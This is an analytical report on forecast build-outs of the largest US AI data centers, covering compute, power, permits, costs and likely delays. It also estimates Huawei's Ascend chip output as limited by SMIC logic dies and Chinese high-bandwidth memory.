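In June, Epoch AI expected Goodnight to set the compute record with 2.0 million H100e in October 2027, followed by Cedar Rapids with 3.5 million in November 2027 and Hyperion with 3.7 million in January 2028. Epoch AI's November ranking of planned sites instead puts Fairwater Wisconsin first, followed by New Carlisle, Stargate New Mexico, Hyperion and Colossus 2. Most of the difference arises because the June analysis stopped in April 2028, a month before Fairwater Wisconsin's completion date, and the November ranking is by power. New Carlisle therefore comes second although it will have less than half of Hyperion's compute,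 and Goodnight and Cedar Rapids use too little power to make the top five.

On October 30, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Cedar Rapids from 3,669,000 to 2,251,000 H100e because it now assumes that Blackwell chips will fill part of the site (*AI data centers updates*, 2026). Its estimate for Hyperion rose by about 12% between June and September. Goodnight's estimated total did not change, but its first building was delayed by six months.

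### Construction so far

Meta began clearing land for Hyperion at Holly Ridge, in northeastern Louisiana, in December 2024. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* (2026) assumes, based on a Meta blog post, that all 1,632 MW will start on January 1, 2028. A single start date is a simplification, since the five largest operating sites all opened in stages. Hyperion's Buildings 1 and 2 already had roofs in April 2026, so part of the site could well run in 2027. Meta says Hyperion will eventually have 5 GW, but Epoch AI has found no concrete evidence of that much at Holly Ridge alone.

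Fairwater Wisconsin, in Mount Pleasant, is the only one of the five sites already running. According to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026), Building 1 started on April 16, 2026, with 446,000 H100e on 369 MW, and Building 2 should double that in February 2027. The other 3.6 million H100e depend on nine buildings whose land Microsoft was still grading in May 2026. Epoch AI allows two years for them, although Building 1 took 33 months from the first land clearing.

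The 2,263 MW estimate also describes an older layout, because it dates from July and Microsoft has since changed the plan. By June, the village board had approved up to 15 data centers (Lehr, 2026, *Microsoft Finishes Constructing Mount Pleasant Data Center, Plans More*). In October, village planners backed a revision with fewer buildings but more than 5.8 million square feet of space (Casey, 2026, *Microsoft Shrinks Data Center Count, Grows Footprint In Mount Pleasant*).

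Crusoe, a developer, is building the Goodnight site in the Texas Panhandle with the same building design it used at Abilene. Google has confirmed that it is Crusoe's partner there, but Epoch AI still lists Google's ownership of the chips as speculative. A state filing gave September 12, 2026, as the completion date for Building 1, but installation of cooling equipment had only begun that April, so Epoch AI's *Goodnight* (2026) moved the start to mid-December. Building 2 should follow in February 2027. The remaining four buildings are about 200 MW each, nearly twice the power of either of the first two. Their October 2027 date is based partly on a filing that lists the end of July as Building 6's completion date.

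Construction of the second phase at Cedar Rapids is ahead of schedule. Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* shows the shells of Buildings 4 to 6 apparently complete on October 23, 2026, and Building 7 nearly 90% roofed, a year before they are due to open. Buildings 1 to 3 looked finished, but many cars and trucks stood beside them, which suggests that crews were still testing the equipment. QTS is the developer, and Epoch AI guesses that the chips and the workload will be Meta's. With B300s in its first three buildings, Cedar Rapids would open with about 511,000 H100e, which is about half of the June projection and too few to put it among the five largest sites in November.

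Stargate New Mexico, also called Project Jupiter, is the least advanced. STACK Infrastructure is developing the site for Oracle and OpenAI, and work started in October 2025. In June 2026, none of the main buildings had a finished roof. The stormwater permit gives December 2027 as the end of construction, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026) adds a year to be cautious. This is the only one of the five dates that includes a large allowance for delay.

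OpenAI has five more unfinished US sites. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated their total facility power, including cooling, and expected the four largest to be complete in the fourth quarter of 2028:

| Stargate site | Total power (GW) | H100e | Power source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | 4.2 million | On-site gas |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | 2.9 million | Grid |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | 2.6 million | Grid |
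| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | 2.5 million | On-site, type unknown |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 | Under 0.3 million | Grid |

The Shackelford County site is large enough to compete with Hyperion, but in April only the first of its ten planned buildings was getting its roof.

### Why compute grows faster than power

From Colossus 2 in November 2026 to Hyperion in January 2028, the largest site's IT power would grow by 31% and its compute would grow 2.8 times. Nearly all of the difference between these growth rates comes from the change of chips.

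The October revision of Cedar Rapids shows how the analysts rate Rubin. They assume 202,000 B300s and 196,800 Rubins, with a total of 2,251,000 H100e. A B300 counts as about 2.53 H100e, so the B300s supply 511,000. That leaves 1,740,000 for the Rubins, or 8.8 each. For the power per chip, Epoch AI's *QTS Cedar Rapids* (2026) gave 448 MW for Buildings 1 to 3 and 685 MW for Buildings 4 to 7 in July. If the power estimates still hold, and B300s fill the first group of buildings and Rubins the second, the comparison works out as follows:

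| | B300 | Rubin | Rubin ÷ B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100e per chip | 2.5 | 8.8 | 3.5 |
| IT power per chip (kW) | 2.2 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| H100e per kW | 1.14 | 2.54 | 2.2 |

A Rubin chip uses more electricity than a B300 but does far more computation per watt. Hyperion's projected ratio is also 2.54 H100e per kilowatt, so the analysts appear to assume it will use Rubin chips throughout. At Fairwater Wisconsin, the ratio rises from 1.2 in the first two buildings to 2.4 in the later nine. Stargate New Mexico's ratio is 2.9, which suggests that the analysts expect chips to become even more efficient by late 2028.

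Other companies' chips are improving too, including Amazon's Trainium at New Carlisle. At Anthropic's Lake Mariner site, Google's seventh-generation TPU reaches about 1.4 H100e per kilowatt. H100e measures only peak speed, so actual training will speed up by less if memory and networks improve more slowly.

### Electricity

In 2026, finished buildings at Prometheus stood idle for months because the gas plants meant to power them weren't ready, and several of the new sites depend on similar power arrangements.

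The utility Entergy Louisiana is building three 754 MW gas plants for Hyperion's first phase. Epoch AI assumes that they will back up a 1.8 GW grid connection, with new substations for that load in service by December 2026. But according to Entergy's progress reports, as covered in WWNO's *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar* (2026), the contractor for one plant, Waterford 5, was still preparing the site in November. The plant's expected cost had risen from $1.079 billion to $1.755 billion, partly because poor ground means it now needs 120-foot piles. Entergy had also acquired only 41 of the 320 strips of land it needs for the project, and was suing the owners of 14 tracts along a nearly 58-mile power line to obtain land.

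Hyperion could still open if Entergy's new power plants are late. At the usual average draw of 60% to 80% of capacity, a campus of about 2.06 GW would use 1.2 to 1.7 GW, less than the grid connection could carry. But Entergy proposed the plants because it needed more generation to serve Meta, and it may limit Meta's supply until they run.

Entergy has applied to build seven more gas plants for Meta's Hyperion data center, and state regulators will consider the application in December. *As Entergy pushes to fast-track 10 new gas plants for Meta* (The Lens, 2026), by the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposes the fast-track process, says the expansion would more than double the data center's power demand. The ten plants would have a combined capacity of 7.54 GW. A refusal would block Hyperion's growth after 2028 but would not affect the first phase.

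At Cedar Rapids, by contrast, construction is ahead of the power supply. A QTS shell company asked the grid operator for 616 MW, about enough for the first three buildings and their cooling. The whole site would need more than twice as much. Unless QTS obtains the rest by late 2027, Buildings 4 to 7, which account for more than three quarters of the planned compute, could stand empty.

According to Cleanview's *Crusoe Goodnight Campus*, four buildings at Goodnight will draw on the regional grid, and Buildings 5 and 6 will run entirely on gas turbines at the site. Cleanview also reports that Crusoe applied for a permit for a 933 MW gas plant in January 2026. Stargate New Mexico will use up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells, which produce electricity from gas without burning it. Few suppliers or operators have experience with fuel cells on that scale, so the site's power supply is harder to forecast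 than a gas plant's.

### Approvals and local opposition

A pause on new data-center approvals in Texas would probably have little effect before 2029, although the state has 15 of the sites that Epoch AI's *Data centers* covers, more than any other. Goodnight, Shackelford County, Milam County and Microsoft's campus at Abilene are all under construction, and a large site that still lacked approval would struggle to open by the end of 2028 anyway. Goodnight also connects to the Southwest Power Pool, which serves the Panhandle, and not to ERCOT, which runs the grid in most of Texas. Its gas plant would be the part most exposed to a pause if regulators were still considering the permit.

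Other sites have met vocal opposition. NPR's *An inside look at the massive data center* (2026) describes angry protests, several lawsuits and arrests for civil disobedience over the Stargate site in Port Washington, Wisconsin, whose mayor supports the project. Lordstown has banned future data centers, and residents have opposed the Michigan site. Mount Pleasant residents filed a class action over noise soon after Microsoft opened its first building there, according to ServerNews' *Передовой ИИ ЦОД Microsoft Fairwater в Висконсине* (2026).

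The dispute in Louisiana is mostly about who will pay for the power plants, which will run for longer than Meta's 15-year contract with Entergy. An analysis by the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis found that other customers could bear some of the cost (White, 2026, *Report warns Meta’s power build-out could drive up Entergy customers’ bills*). Davante Lewis, one of the regulators who will vote in December, said that few people had asked him to approve the new plants (Alford and Jacobs, 2026, *‘LaPolitics’: Who pays if Meta bails on $50B Richland Parish project?*). So far these disputes have threatened later expansions more than the five sites in the schedule, where construction was already well under way.

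### Chips and memory

The five sites would need about 17.6 million H100e beyond what Fairwater Wisconsin already has. Epoch AI estimates that all AI chips sold worldwide through the end of 2025 total 20.2 million H100e. Meeting the sites' need entirely with Rubins would take about 2 million chips, and the developers would be competing for them with companies building other data centers.

Each Rubin also needs high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory beside an AI chip's processor. If the chips or the memory run short, a site could still open on time with fewer chips or older ones. Epoch AI now expects older chips at Cedar Rapids. It replaced about 129,000 Rubins with 202,000 B300s in its estimate, and the most likely reason is that the first three buildings will be ready before QTS's customer can get enough Rubins.

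Chip choice could reduce Hyperion's computing capacity more than a delay would. If the site used only B300s, the same 1,632 MW would support about 1.9 million H100e, less than half the current projection and only slightly more than Colossus 2 should have in February 2027.

### Money

The five sites have an estimated capital cost of almost $300 billion, using the July figure for Cedar Rapids. Epoch AI's cost estimates come to about $38 million per megawatt of IT power at each of Abilene, Hyperion, Fairwater Wisconsin and Stargate New Mexico. Rubin chips do more computation per megawatt, so the cost per H100e falls from about $31,000 at Abilene to $15,000 at Hyperion. Switching to newer chips is therefore attractive even for a company short of cash, unless Nvidia raises its prices by more than the analysts assume.

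Published cost totals for Hyperion vary widely because they cover different things. *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 5-gigawatt Louisiana data center* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that Meta increased its budget from $10 billion to $50 billion in July 2026. Epoch AI puts the first phase alone at $61.8 billion. The Next Web's *Meta’s $200 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana* puts a campus with ten gas plants at more than $200 billion, and reports that Meta raised $27 billion through a deal that keeps the debt off its balance sheet.

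Such deals matter more as spending grows. In June, Isabel Juniewicz of Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to use savings, borrow or bring in partners to fund further growth. In August, Campbell Hutcheson, also of Epoch AI, used Anthropic's build-out to argue that financing is still unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. One fast-growing company is weak evidence for the whole industry, but the Abilene expansion gives his view some support, because Microsoft took over the capacity when OpenAI pulled out. A general shortage of credit might still end such a project.

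### How late the sites are likely to be

Past build times support both optimistic and pessimistic schedules. Epoch AI (2025) found that companies can build gigawatt-scale sites in two years or less. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that build times in Epoch AI's data range from just over a year to about 3.6 years.

Checking how accurate Epoch AI's June 2026 forecasts were is a better test. The table gives the latest estimate for eight of the larger US projects.

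| Project stage | June 2026 forecast | Latest estimate | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, 1.1 million H100e | July 1, 2026 | June 15, 2026 | None |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Buildings 3–4 | June 14, 2026 | Mid-June 2026 | None |
| Goodnight, Building 1 | June 15, 2026 | Dec 15, 2026 | 6 months |
| New Carlisle, Buildings 17–18 | June 21, 2026 | Oct 19, 2026 | 4 months |
| Prometheus, 1 million H100e | Oct 1, 2026 | July 2027 | 9 months |
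| Lake Mariner, about 0.3 million H100e | Oct 31, 2026 | Oct 31, 2026 | None |
| Abilene, Buildings 7–8 | Nov 1, 2026 | Nov 2026 | Under 1 month |
| Cedar Rapids, Buildings 1–3 | Nov 15, 2026 | Not running on Oct 23 | Unknown |

Three of the eight slipped by more than three months, with an average delay of just over six. The forecasts may be less accurate than this record suggests, because Epoch AI generates its list of updates automatically, and an opening on exactly the forecast date may only mean that nobody had revised it. The satellite-analysis company SynMax similarly judged in April that at least 40% of the AI data centers due in 2026 were at risk of delays of more than three months. gentic.news' *Satellite Data Shows 40% of 2026 AI Data Centers at Risk* (2026), a machine-written summary of press reports, reports that construction executives blamed a shortage of electricians and pipe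 fitters, while OpenAI and Oracle said their projects were on time.

Those June forecasts looked only a few months ahead. The new record sites are due in 10 to 25 months, so a realistic allowance for delay is about six months, with some sites on time and others nearly a year late. The risk also varies by site. Counting from land clearing, Amazon has added about 32 MW of IT power a month at New Carlisle, and the builders of Abilene added about 28. To finish on schedule, Goodnight needs about 35 MW a month, Cedar Rapids about 33, and Hyperion and Stargate New Mexico about 45. The nine new buildings at Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin need 64, slightly more than SpaceXAI achieved at Colossus 2, where it started with an existing warehouse. Large projects can use more crews at once, but Microsoft's schedule leaves little room for delays. At New Carlisle's pace, Hyperion would be complete in early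 2029.

The largest US site at the end of 2027 will probably have about 2 million H100e, with a likely range of 1.8 to 2.3 million. If every new site were six months late, none would be complete by then, and Colossus 2 would still be the largest, at about 1.8 million. Cedar Rapids would have 2.3 million if it opened on time. Hyperion would have 2.1 million with half of its first phase open and 4.1 million with all of it. Meta probably has at most a one-in-five chance of finishing the whole phase by December 31, a day ahead of the projected date.

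The range for the end of 2028 is wider, from 2.3 to 5.1 million H100e, with about 4.1 million most likely. Hyperion could be almost a year late and Fairwater Wisconsin seven months late, and both would still open in time. Stargate New Mexico would set the upper figure only if it met its December 31 date. Cedar Rapids would reach the low figure with its full power supply, as would Hyperion with just over half of its planned chips. Both ranges exclude Epoch AI's usual error in estimating a site's compute, a factor of 1.3 to 1.5.

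Even the high figure is well below the recent trend. Extending Ben Cottier's curve, which grows 3.3-fold a year, gives about 5.3 million H100e at the start of 2028 and more than 17 million at the end. In June he expected the record for the largest site to return to the trend when Cedar Rapids and Hyperion opened, but the projected size of Cedar Rapids has since fallen by more than a third. A site big enough to close the gap by the end of 2028 would have to be under construction already, and Epoch AI believes it has found most of the sites that could hold the record before then.

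## How many AI chips China can make

US export controls restrict the chips that Chinese companies can buy. Some companies smuggle Nvidia chips or rent them abroad. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) argues that new US rules could close those routes, and that China can build AI data centers that compete with America's in scale only if it develops a fully self-sufficient chip supply chain.

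Making an AI chip takes three main steps. A foundry prints logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, on wafers. A memory maker stacks memory dies to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A packaging firm then mounts the logic and memory side by side on a common base. The scarcest part limits how many chips can be finished. Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series. The foundry SMIC now prints most of their logic dies, and CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, is trying to supply the HBM.

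| Chip | Volume supply | H100e | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | H100e per TB of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | 0.76 | 128 | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 0.51 | 128 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 0.51 | 96 or 144 | 4.0 | 5.3 or 3.5 |
| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 (planned) | 1.0 | 288 | 9.6 | 3.5 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 2.5 | 288 | 8.0 | 8.8 |

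Most of these specifications come from Epoch AI's (2026) study of Huawei's chip production and from *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). The 960DT's memory figures come from a Russian press article, *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026). The 960DT's H100e value assumes that Huawei doubles the 950's performance as promised. The last column is calculated by division.

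The two versions of the 950 use the same logic dies with different memory. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, the stage in which a trained model processes a prompt. The 950DT has faster memory, which suits it to generating the answer and to training.

### Logic dies from SMIC

The export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, out of China. SMIC's best mass-production process, the 7 nm-class N+3, fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimeter. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, fits about 224 million with the process it uses for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage through 2030.

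SMIC also loses more of what it prints. Its yield, the share of dies that work, was reportedly below 50% at 7 nm in 2025, compared with 90% at TSMC, according to Blablová and Rahman. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. If defects are spread evenly, then

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone chip with a 70% yield, which implies a yield of only 12% for an 800 mm² die. By the same formula, the yield would be about 18% for the 910C's dies of about 665 mm² and 35% for the 950's dies of about 400 mm². More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so SMIC would get more than three times as many good dies per wafer for the 950 as for the 910C. Both chips use two dies, so Huawei would get more than twice as much computing power from each wafer with the 950, even though its peak speed is a third lower than the 910C's.

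Huawei did not have to make that trade earlier because it had a stock of foreign dies. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., SemiAnalysis, 2025) estimated that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of export controls, and projected that this stock would run out by about mid-2026.

Even at these low yields, the 950 needs little of SMIC's capacity. A standard wafer holds about 140 dies of 400 mm², of which about 50 would work. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.07 million 950s in 2026, which would take about 43,000 wafers, or 3,500 a month. That is about 6% of the 60,000 wafers a month that Patel and colleagues forecast SMIC could process at 7 nm and below in 2026. This calculation uses the phone chip's yield only as an illustration, but at half that yield the 950 would still need only about 12%.

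### High-bandwidth memory

The HBM in Huawei's chips has come mostly from South Korea. The US government announced export controls on HBM on December 2, 2024, and required full compliance on December 31. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 11.4 million stacks to China in total, 7 million of them between those dates. Including other suppliers, China collected about 13 million stacks. A 910C uses eight, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips.

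Epoch AI estimates how much of this was left at the start of 2026:

- It assumes that Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks. At 16 GB each, that is 166 million GB.
- Huawei had used it in about 300,000 of the older 910Bs, with 64 GB each, and 610,000 910Cs, with 128 GB each. That is 97 million GB of memory in finished chips.
- One package in five fails, so Huawei actually used about 122 million GB, leaving about 45 million.
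- With the same losses, each new 910C takes 160 GB, so the remainder supports 280,000 chips.

Epoch AI also thinks Huawei used smuggled HBM in 2025, which left enough in the stockpile for another 150,000 910Cs. Those chips bring the 2026 total to 430,000 and use up the stockpile.

No Chinese company could make HBM in volume in the fall of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). CXMT had sent samples of its best version, HBM3E, to several Chinese chip designers and planned limited production by the end of the year. Its yield was about 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at South Korea's SK Hynix. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like the older HBM3.

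Epoch AI's forecast uses SemiAnalysis estimates of how many wafers a month CXMT devotes to HBM: 5,000 at the end of 2025, 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes five months pass between starting a wafer and finishing a chip. Treating the wafer figures as year-end rates and adding this delay cut its estimate for 2026 by a factor of four.

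The wafer estimates are hard to check. Tom's Hardware reports that an HBM packaging plant in Shanghai, due at the end of 2026, will handle about 30,000 "units" a month. That matches the forecast if a unit is a wafer, but if it is a finished stack, the plant could supply only about 7,500 950DTs a month, at four stacks each. The forecast also includes some HBM from XMC, a smaller company in Wuhan that has been building a production line since 2024, but nobody has confirmed any output there.

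Because HBM is scarce, Huawei seems to have designed the 950PR to do without it. Huawei calls the chip's memory its own type of HBM and does not name the manufacturer. But in a purported photograph of the chip, Epoch AI's analysts saw memory modules too far from the logic dies to be HBM. They think the chip uses something close to LPDDR, the cheaper and slower memory found in phones, which CXMT already makes in large quantities.

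### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The table groups the chips by memory source. The last column multiplies the number of chips by the H100e value of each.

| Chip | Memory source | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Samsung stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
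| 950DT | CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 870,000 |

Epoch AI's own estimate of Huawei's output is 880,000 H100e. It estimates that Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100e, so Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips, and each has on average about a seventh of the computing power of an Nvidia chip.

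A full year of Huawei's production would also provide less computing power than a single American site. Colossus 2 had about 1,475,000 H100e at the end of November, two thirds more than all the Ascend chips of 2026 combined. At the top of Epoch AI's range, Huawei produces 6% as much as Nvidia, or about 1.4 million H100e, still slightly less than Colossus 2.

The total number of chips is plausible. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascend units in 2026, although a company's target is not independent evidence of its output. The smuggling figure is the most speculative because Epoch AI inferred it from unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors, CoAsia and Faraday. Patel and colleagues believed in September 2025 that the trade through them had stopped.

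The 950DT figure may also be too high for 2026. Huawei began deploying the chip on its own cloud service in August, but the large systems meant for training were still being tested late in the year, according to 聯合新聞網's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年* (2026). Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, expects mass production at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to 世界新聞網's *華為： AI晶片供需平衡 恐要等到2029年*. If all 320,000 of the 950DTs were delayed until 2027, Huawei's 2026 output would be only about 720,000 H100e.

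Earlier estimates of Huawei's production were mostly too low. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire 2025, Council on Foreign Relations) notes that the US Department of Commerce expected China to make 200,000 AI chips in 2025. McGuire's own "aggressive" case was 800,000, which he described as double the highest public estimates. Patel and colleagues had already estimated 805,000 in September 2025, and Epoch AI's 2026 study also gives 800,000. Stockpiles of foreign dies and memory explain much of the unexpected output, which Huawei cannot repeat in 2027 without new foreign supplies.

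H100e also understates how useful the 950DT is for running finished models. DeepSeek found that one 950DT runs inference at 30% to 40% of the speed of Nvidia's B200, 聯合新聞網 reports. On paper, the 950DT has about 20% of the B200's 8-bit arithmetic speed but half its memory bandwidth, and inference often depends more on memory. By this test, a 950DT would be worth about 0.9 H100e for serving users. Like DeepSeek's test of the 910C, this one provides little evidence about training performance.

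### Why the limit shifts from memory to the chip

To find out what limits Huawei's output, Epoch AI divided the gap between Huawei's output and Nvidia's into two parts: how much working HBM each company can get, and how much computing power it pairs with each gigabyte of HBM. The comparison covers only the chips Huawei can make with Chinese HBM.

| Nvidia's figure divided by Huawei's | 2026 | 2028 |
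|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 | 11 |
| Computing power per GB of HBM | 2.7 | 9 |
| Total computing power (product of the two) | about 200 | about 100 |

In 2026, memory accounts for most of the gap between Huawei and Nvidia. If Huawei had as much HBM as Nvidia, the gap would shrink from about 200-fold to less than threefold, assuming SMIC could supply enough logic dies. By 2028, CXMT should be using more wafers for HBM and wasting fewer of them, which would cut Nvidia's memory advantage to elevenfold. But an extra gigabyte of HBM would then give Huawei only about a ninth as much computing power as it would give Nvidia.

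This second ratio grows because Huawei plans to increase memory and computing power together. The 960DT has twice the computing power and twice the memory of the 144 GB version of the 950DT. Nvidia, by contrast, is expected to move most of its production to Rubin Ultra, which Epoch AI assumes has far more computing power than the B300 but slightly less memory.

Huawei also cannot rely on denser transistors to improve its chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC to make the 960 with the same N+3 process as the 950, and the 970 with a process only about 20% denser. Most of the planned fourfold improvement from the 950 to the 970 must therefore come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Larger dies have lower yields, and a larger package wastes more silicon and memory when it fails. China is strong in packaging, which does not seem to limit output now but would become more important with such large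 chips. Huawei plans to stack logic dies vertically to get around SMIC's limits, but Epoch AI does not expect an Ascend chip to use the technique before 2030.

The ninefold figure depends on the design of Rubin Ultra, which is still uncertain. Early reports put its memory at 1 TB, while recent ones mention as little as 192 GB, and Epoch AI assumes 256 GB. With 1 TB, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte would be only two- or threefold, and memory would still be Huawei's main problem in 2028. Nvidia would also make fewer chips, since each would use four times as much memory, so the total gap would be closer to 25- to 30-fold than to 100-fold. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, the gap stays above 20-fold.

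Huawei is closer to Nvidia in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic performance. Its domestic chips provide about 1.4% of Nvidia's total bandwidth in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028.

### Projections for 2027 and 2028

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would make just under 1 million H100e in 2028 using only Chinese HBM, or about 1% of Nvidia's output. The equivalent figure for 2026 is about 120,000 H100e, so a constant growth rate would give about 350,000 in 2027.

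The table compares this forecast with those of McGuire and SemiAnalysis. They forecast numbers of chips, which are converted here to H100e at 0.76 per 910C and 0.51 per 950.

| Forecast for Huawei | 2026 (H100e) | 2027 (H100e) | 2028 (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, all memory sources | 880,000 | – | – |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 120,000 | 350,000 | 1 million |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM plus ten times as much smuggled | – | – | 11 million |
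| McGuire, median case | 630,000 | 1.0 million | – |
| McGuire, aggressive case | 1.3 million | 2.0 million | – |
| Patel and colleagues, Chinese HBM only | 190,000–230,000 | – | – |
| Patel and colleagues, unlimited HBM | 3.8 million | – | – |

McGuire's forecasts start from chip production and do not model memory separately. His aggressive case has Huawei making 4 million Ascend 950s in 2027. If they were all 950DTs with 96 GB each, they would need 384 million GB of HBM, about five times what Epoch AI's model implies China will produce that year. Huawei could make that many only by using slower memory in most of them or by smuggling much more HBM.

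The forecast based on Chinese HBM leaves out low-bandwidth chips like the 950PR. If Huawei made as many of these in 2027 as in 2026, and smuggled HBM at the same rate, its 2027 total would be about 770,000 H100e, 12% less than in 2026. The most likely reason for such a fall is that the Samsung stockpile would run out, since the 910Cs it supplied account for more than a third of the 2026 total. If Huawei instead doubled its output of low-bandwidth chips, the 2027 total would be about 1.2 million H100e. The same reasoning gives 1.4 to 1.8 million for 2028.

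Smuggled memory could change these totals more than any other factor. Huawei has told some customers that its next chip, the 960DT, will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves, according to an investigation by The Information described in *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026). US rules ban exports of HBM on its own, but they judge a packaged chip by its processor. One smuggler therefore has Asian packaging firms attach HBM to processors too weak to be useful, then ships the packages to Hong Kong. Couriers carry them into mainland China, where workshops heat them to remove the memory, often breaking it. This account relies on anonymous dealers and does not include volumes. A US rule released on November 16, 2026, tightens controls on foundries and packaging firms (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026),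 which could make such schemes harder.

Epoch AI tested an extreme case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese companies supply to it. Huawei's output would rise to about 11 million H100e, or 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI calls this implausible because the memory would cost over $40 billion even at a low price of $15 per gigabyte. That is close to the price a year ago, when a unit of HBM3E sold in China for several hundred dollars, but a Shenzhen broker now quotes about $4,000. If a unit is one stack of 24 or 36 GB, the same quantity of memory would cost $300 billion to $450 billion at the broker's price.

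Smuggling a smaller amount of HBM is more realistic. If smuggling supplied as much HBM as Chinese companies do, Huawei's output would reach about 2 million H100e in 2028, or 2% of Nvidia's, since output rises roughly in proportion to memory. Price would still be an obstacle. At $4,000 each, the four stacks in a 950DT would cost $16,000, most of the $20,000 or so that Epoch AI assumes for the whole chip. Inc. Russia reports that Huawei has already raised the 950DT's price by 60%, blaming a component shortage.

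### The optimistic case for Huawei

Patel and colleagues make the strongest argument that Huawei could produce far more. They estimate that SMIC could print the logic dies for more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, and SMIC and Huawei are both adding capacity. That many chips would equal 3.8 million H100e, about a sixth of Nvidia's output. But they forecast much lower production because they expected CXMT to make only about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They wrote that Huawei would make fewer than 1 million chips without more foreign HBM.

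Epoch AI's higher estimate of 1.5 million chips is consistent with this. Half of those chips are 950PRs, which do not need HBM, and Patel and colleagues considered slower memory unsuitable for leading models. The other 750,000 are within Patel and colleagues' limit. SMIC's spare capacity helped Huawei, but mainly by letting it make a chip suited to one stage of inference.

At its 2026 annual conference, Huawei also moved the 960DT's release up from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year and promised the 970 in 2028 and the 980 in 2029, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). Epoch AI and McGuire both expected Nvidia's best chip to be about 17 times as powerful as Huawei's in 2027. If Huawei ships the 960DT on time, Nvidia's Rubin will be about nine times as powerful.

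Releasing the 960DT earlier does not mean more total computing power while HBM is scarce. Each 960DT needs 288 GB of HBM, as much as two or three 950DTs, and provides a third less computing power per gigabyte than the 96 GB version of the 950DT. If Huawei used all the Chinese HBM it can expect in 2027 for 960DTs, it could make only about 275,000.

Huawei is also developing its own HBM. Its engineers will present a design with a 4,096-bit connection, twice as wide as the current HBM4 standard, at a chip conference in 2027, according to *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?*. The design bonds whole wafers together, which requires very precise alignment and could lower yields. Huawei probably can't make this memory in volume yet, since it is telling customers that the 960DT will depend on South Korean suppliers.

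Huawei mainly compensates for its weaker chips by linking thousands of them into a single system, called a SuperPoD. Inc. Russia reports that Morgan Stanley analyst Charlie Chan argues such systems, along with better packaging and optical networks, are narrowing the gap with Nvidia. Epoch AI also considers large systems the area where Huawei is most competitive. Huawei says that customers have deployed more than 1,000 of its 384-chip 910C systems. If all are full size, they contain at least 384,000 chips, or about 290,000 H100e.

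Linking chips can make a single system more powerful, but it does not increase the supply of memory. An Nvidia rack with 72 B300s has about 182 H100e of computing power and 21 TB of HBM. Matching that computing power takes 360 of Huawei's 950DTs, which need 35 to 52 TB. Huawei therefore uses 1.7 to 2.5 times as much HBM, the scarcest component, for the same peak speed. McGuire estimates that even in his aggressive case, Huawei could build only about 600 SuperPoDs of 8,192 chips by 2027, while Nvidia would make almost 300,000 of its racks.

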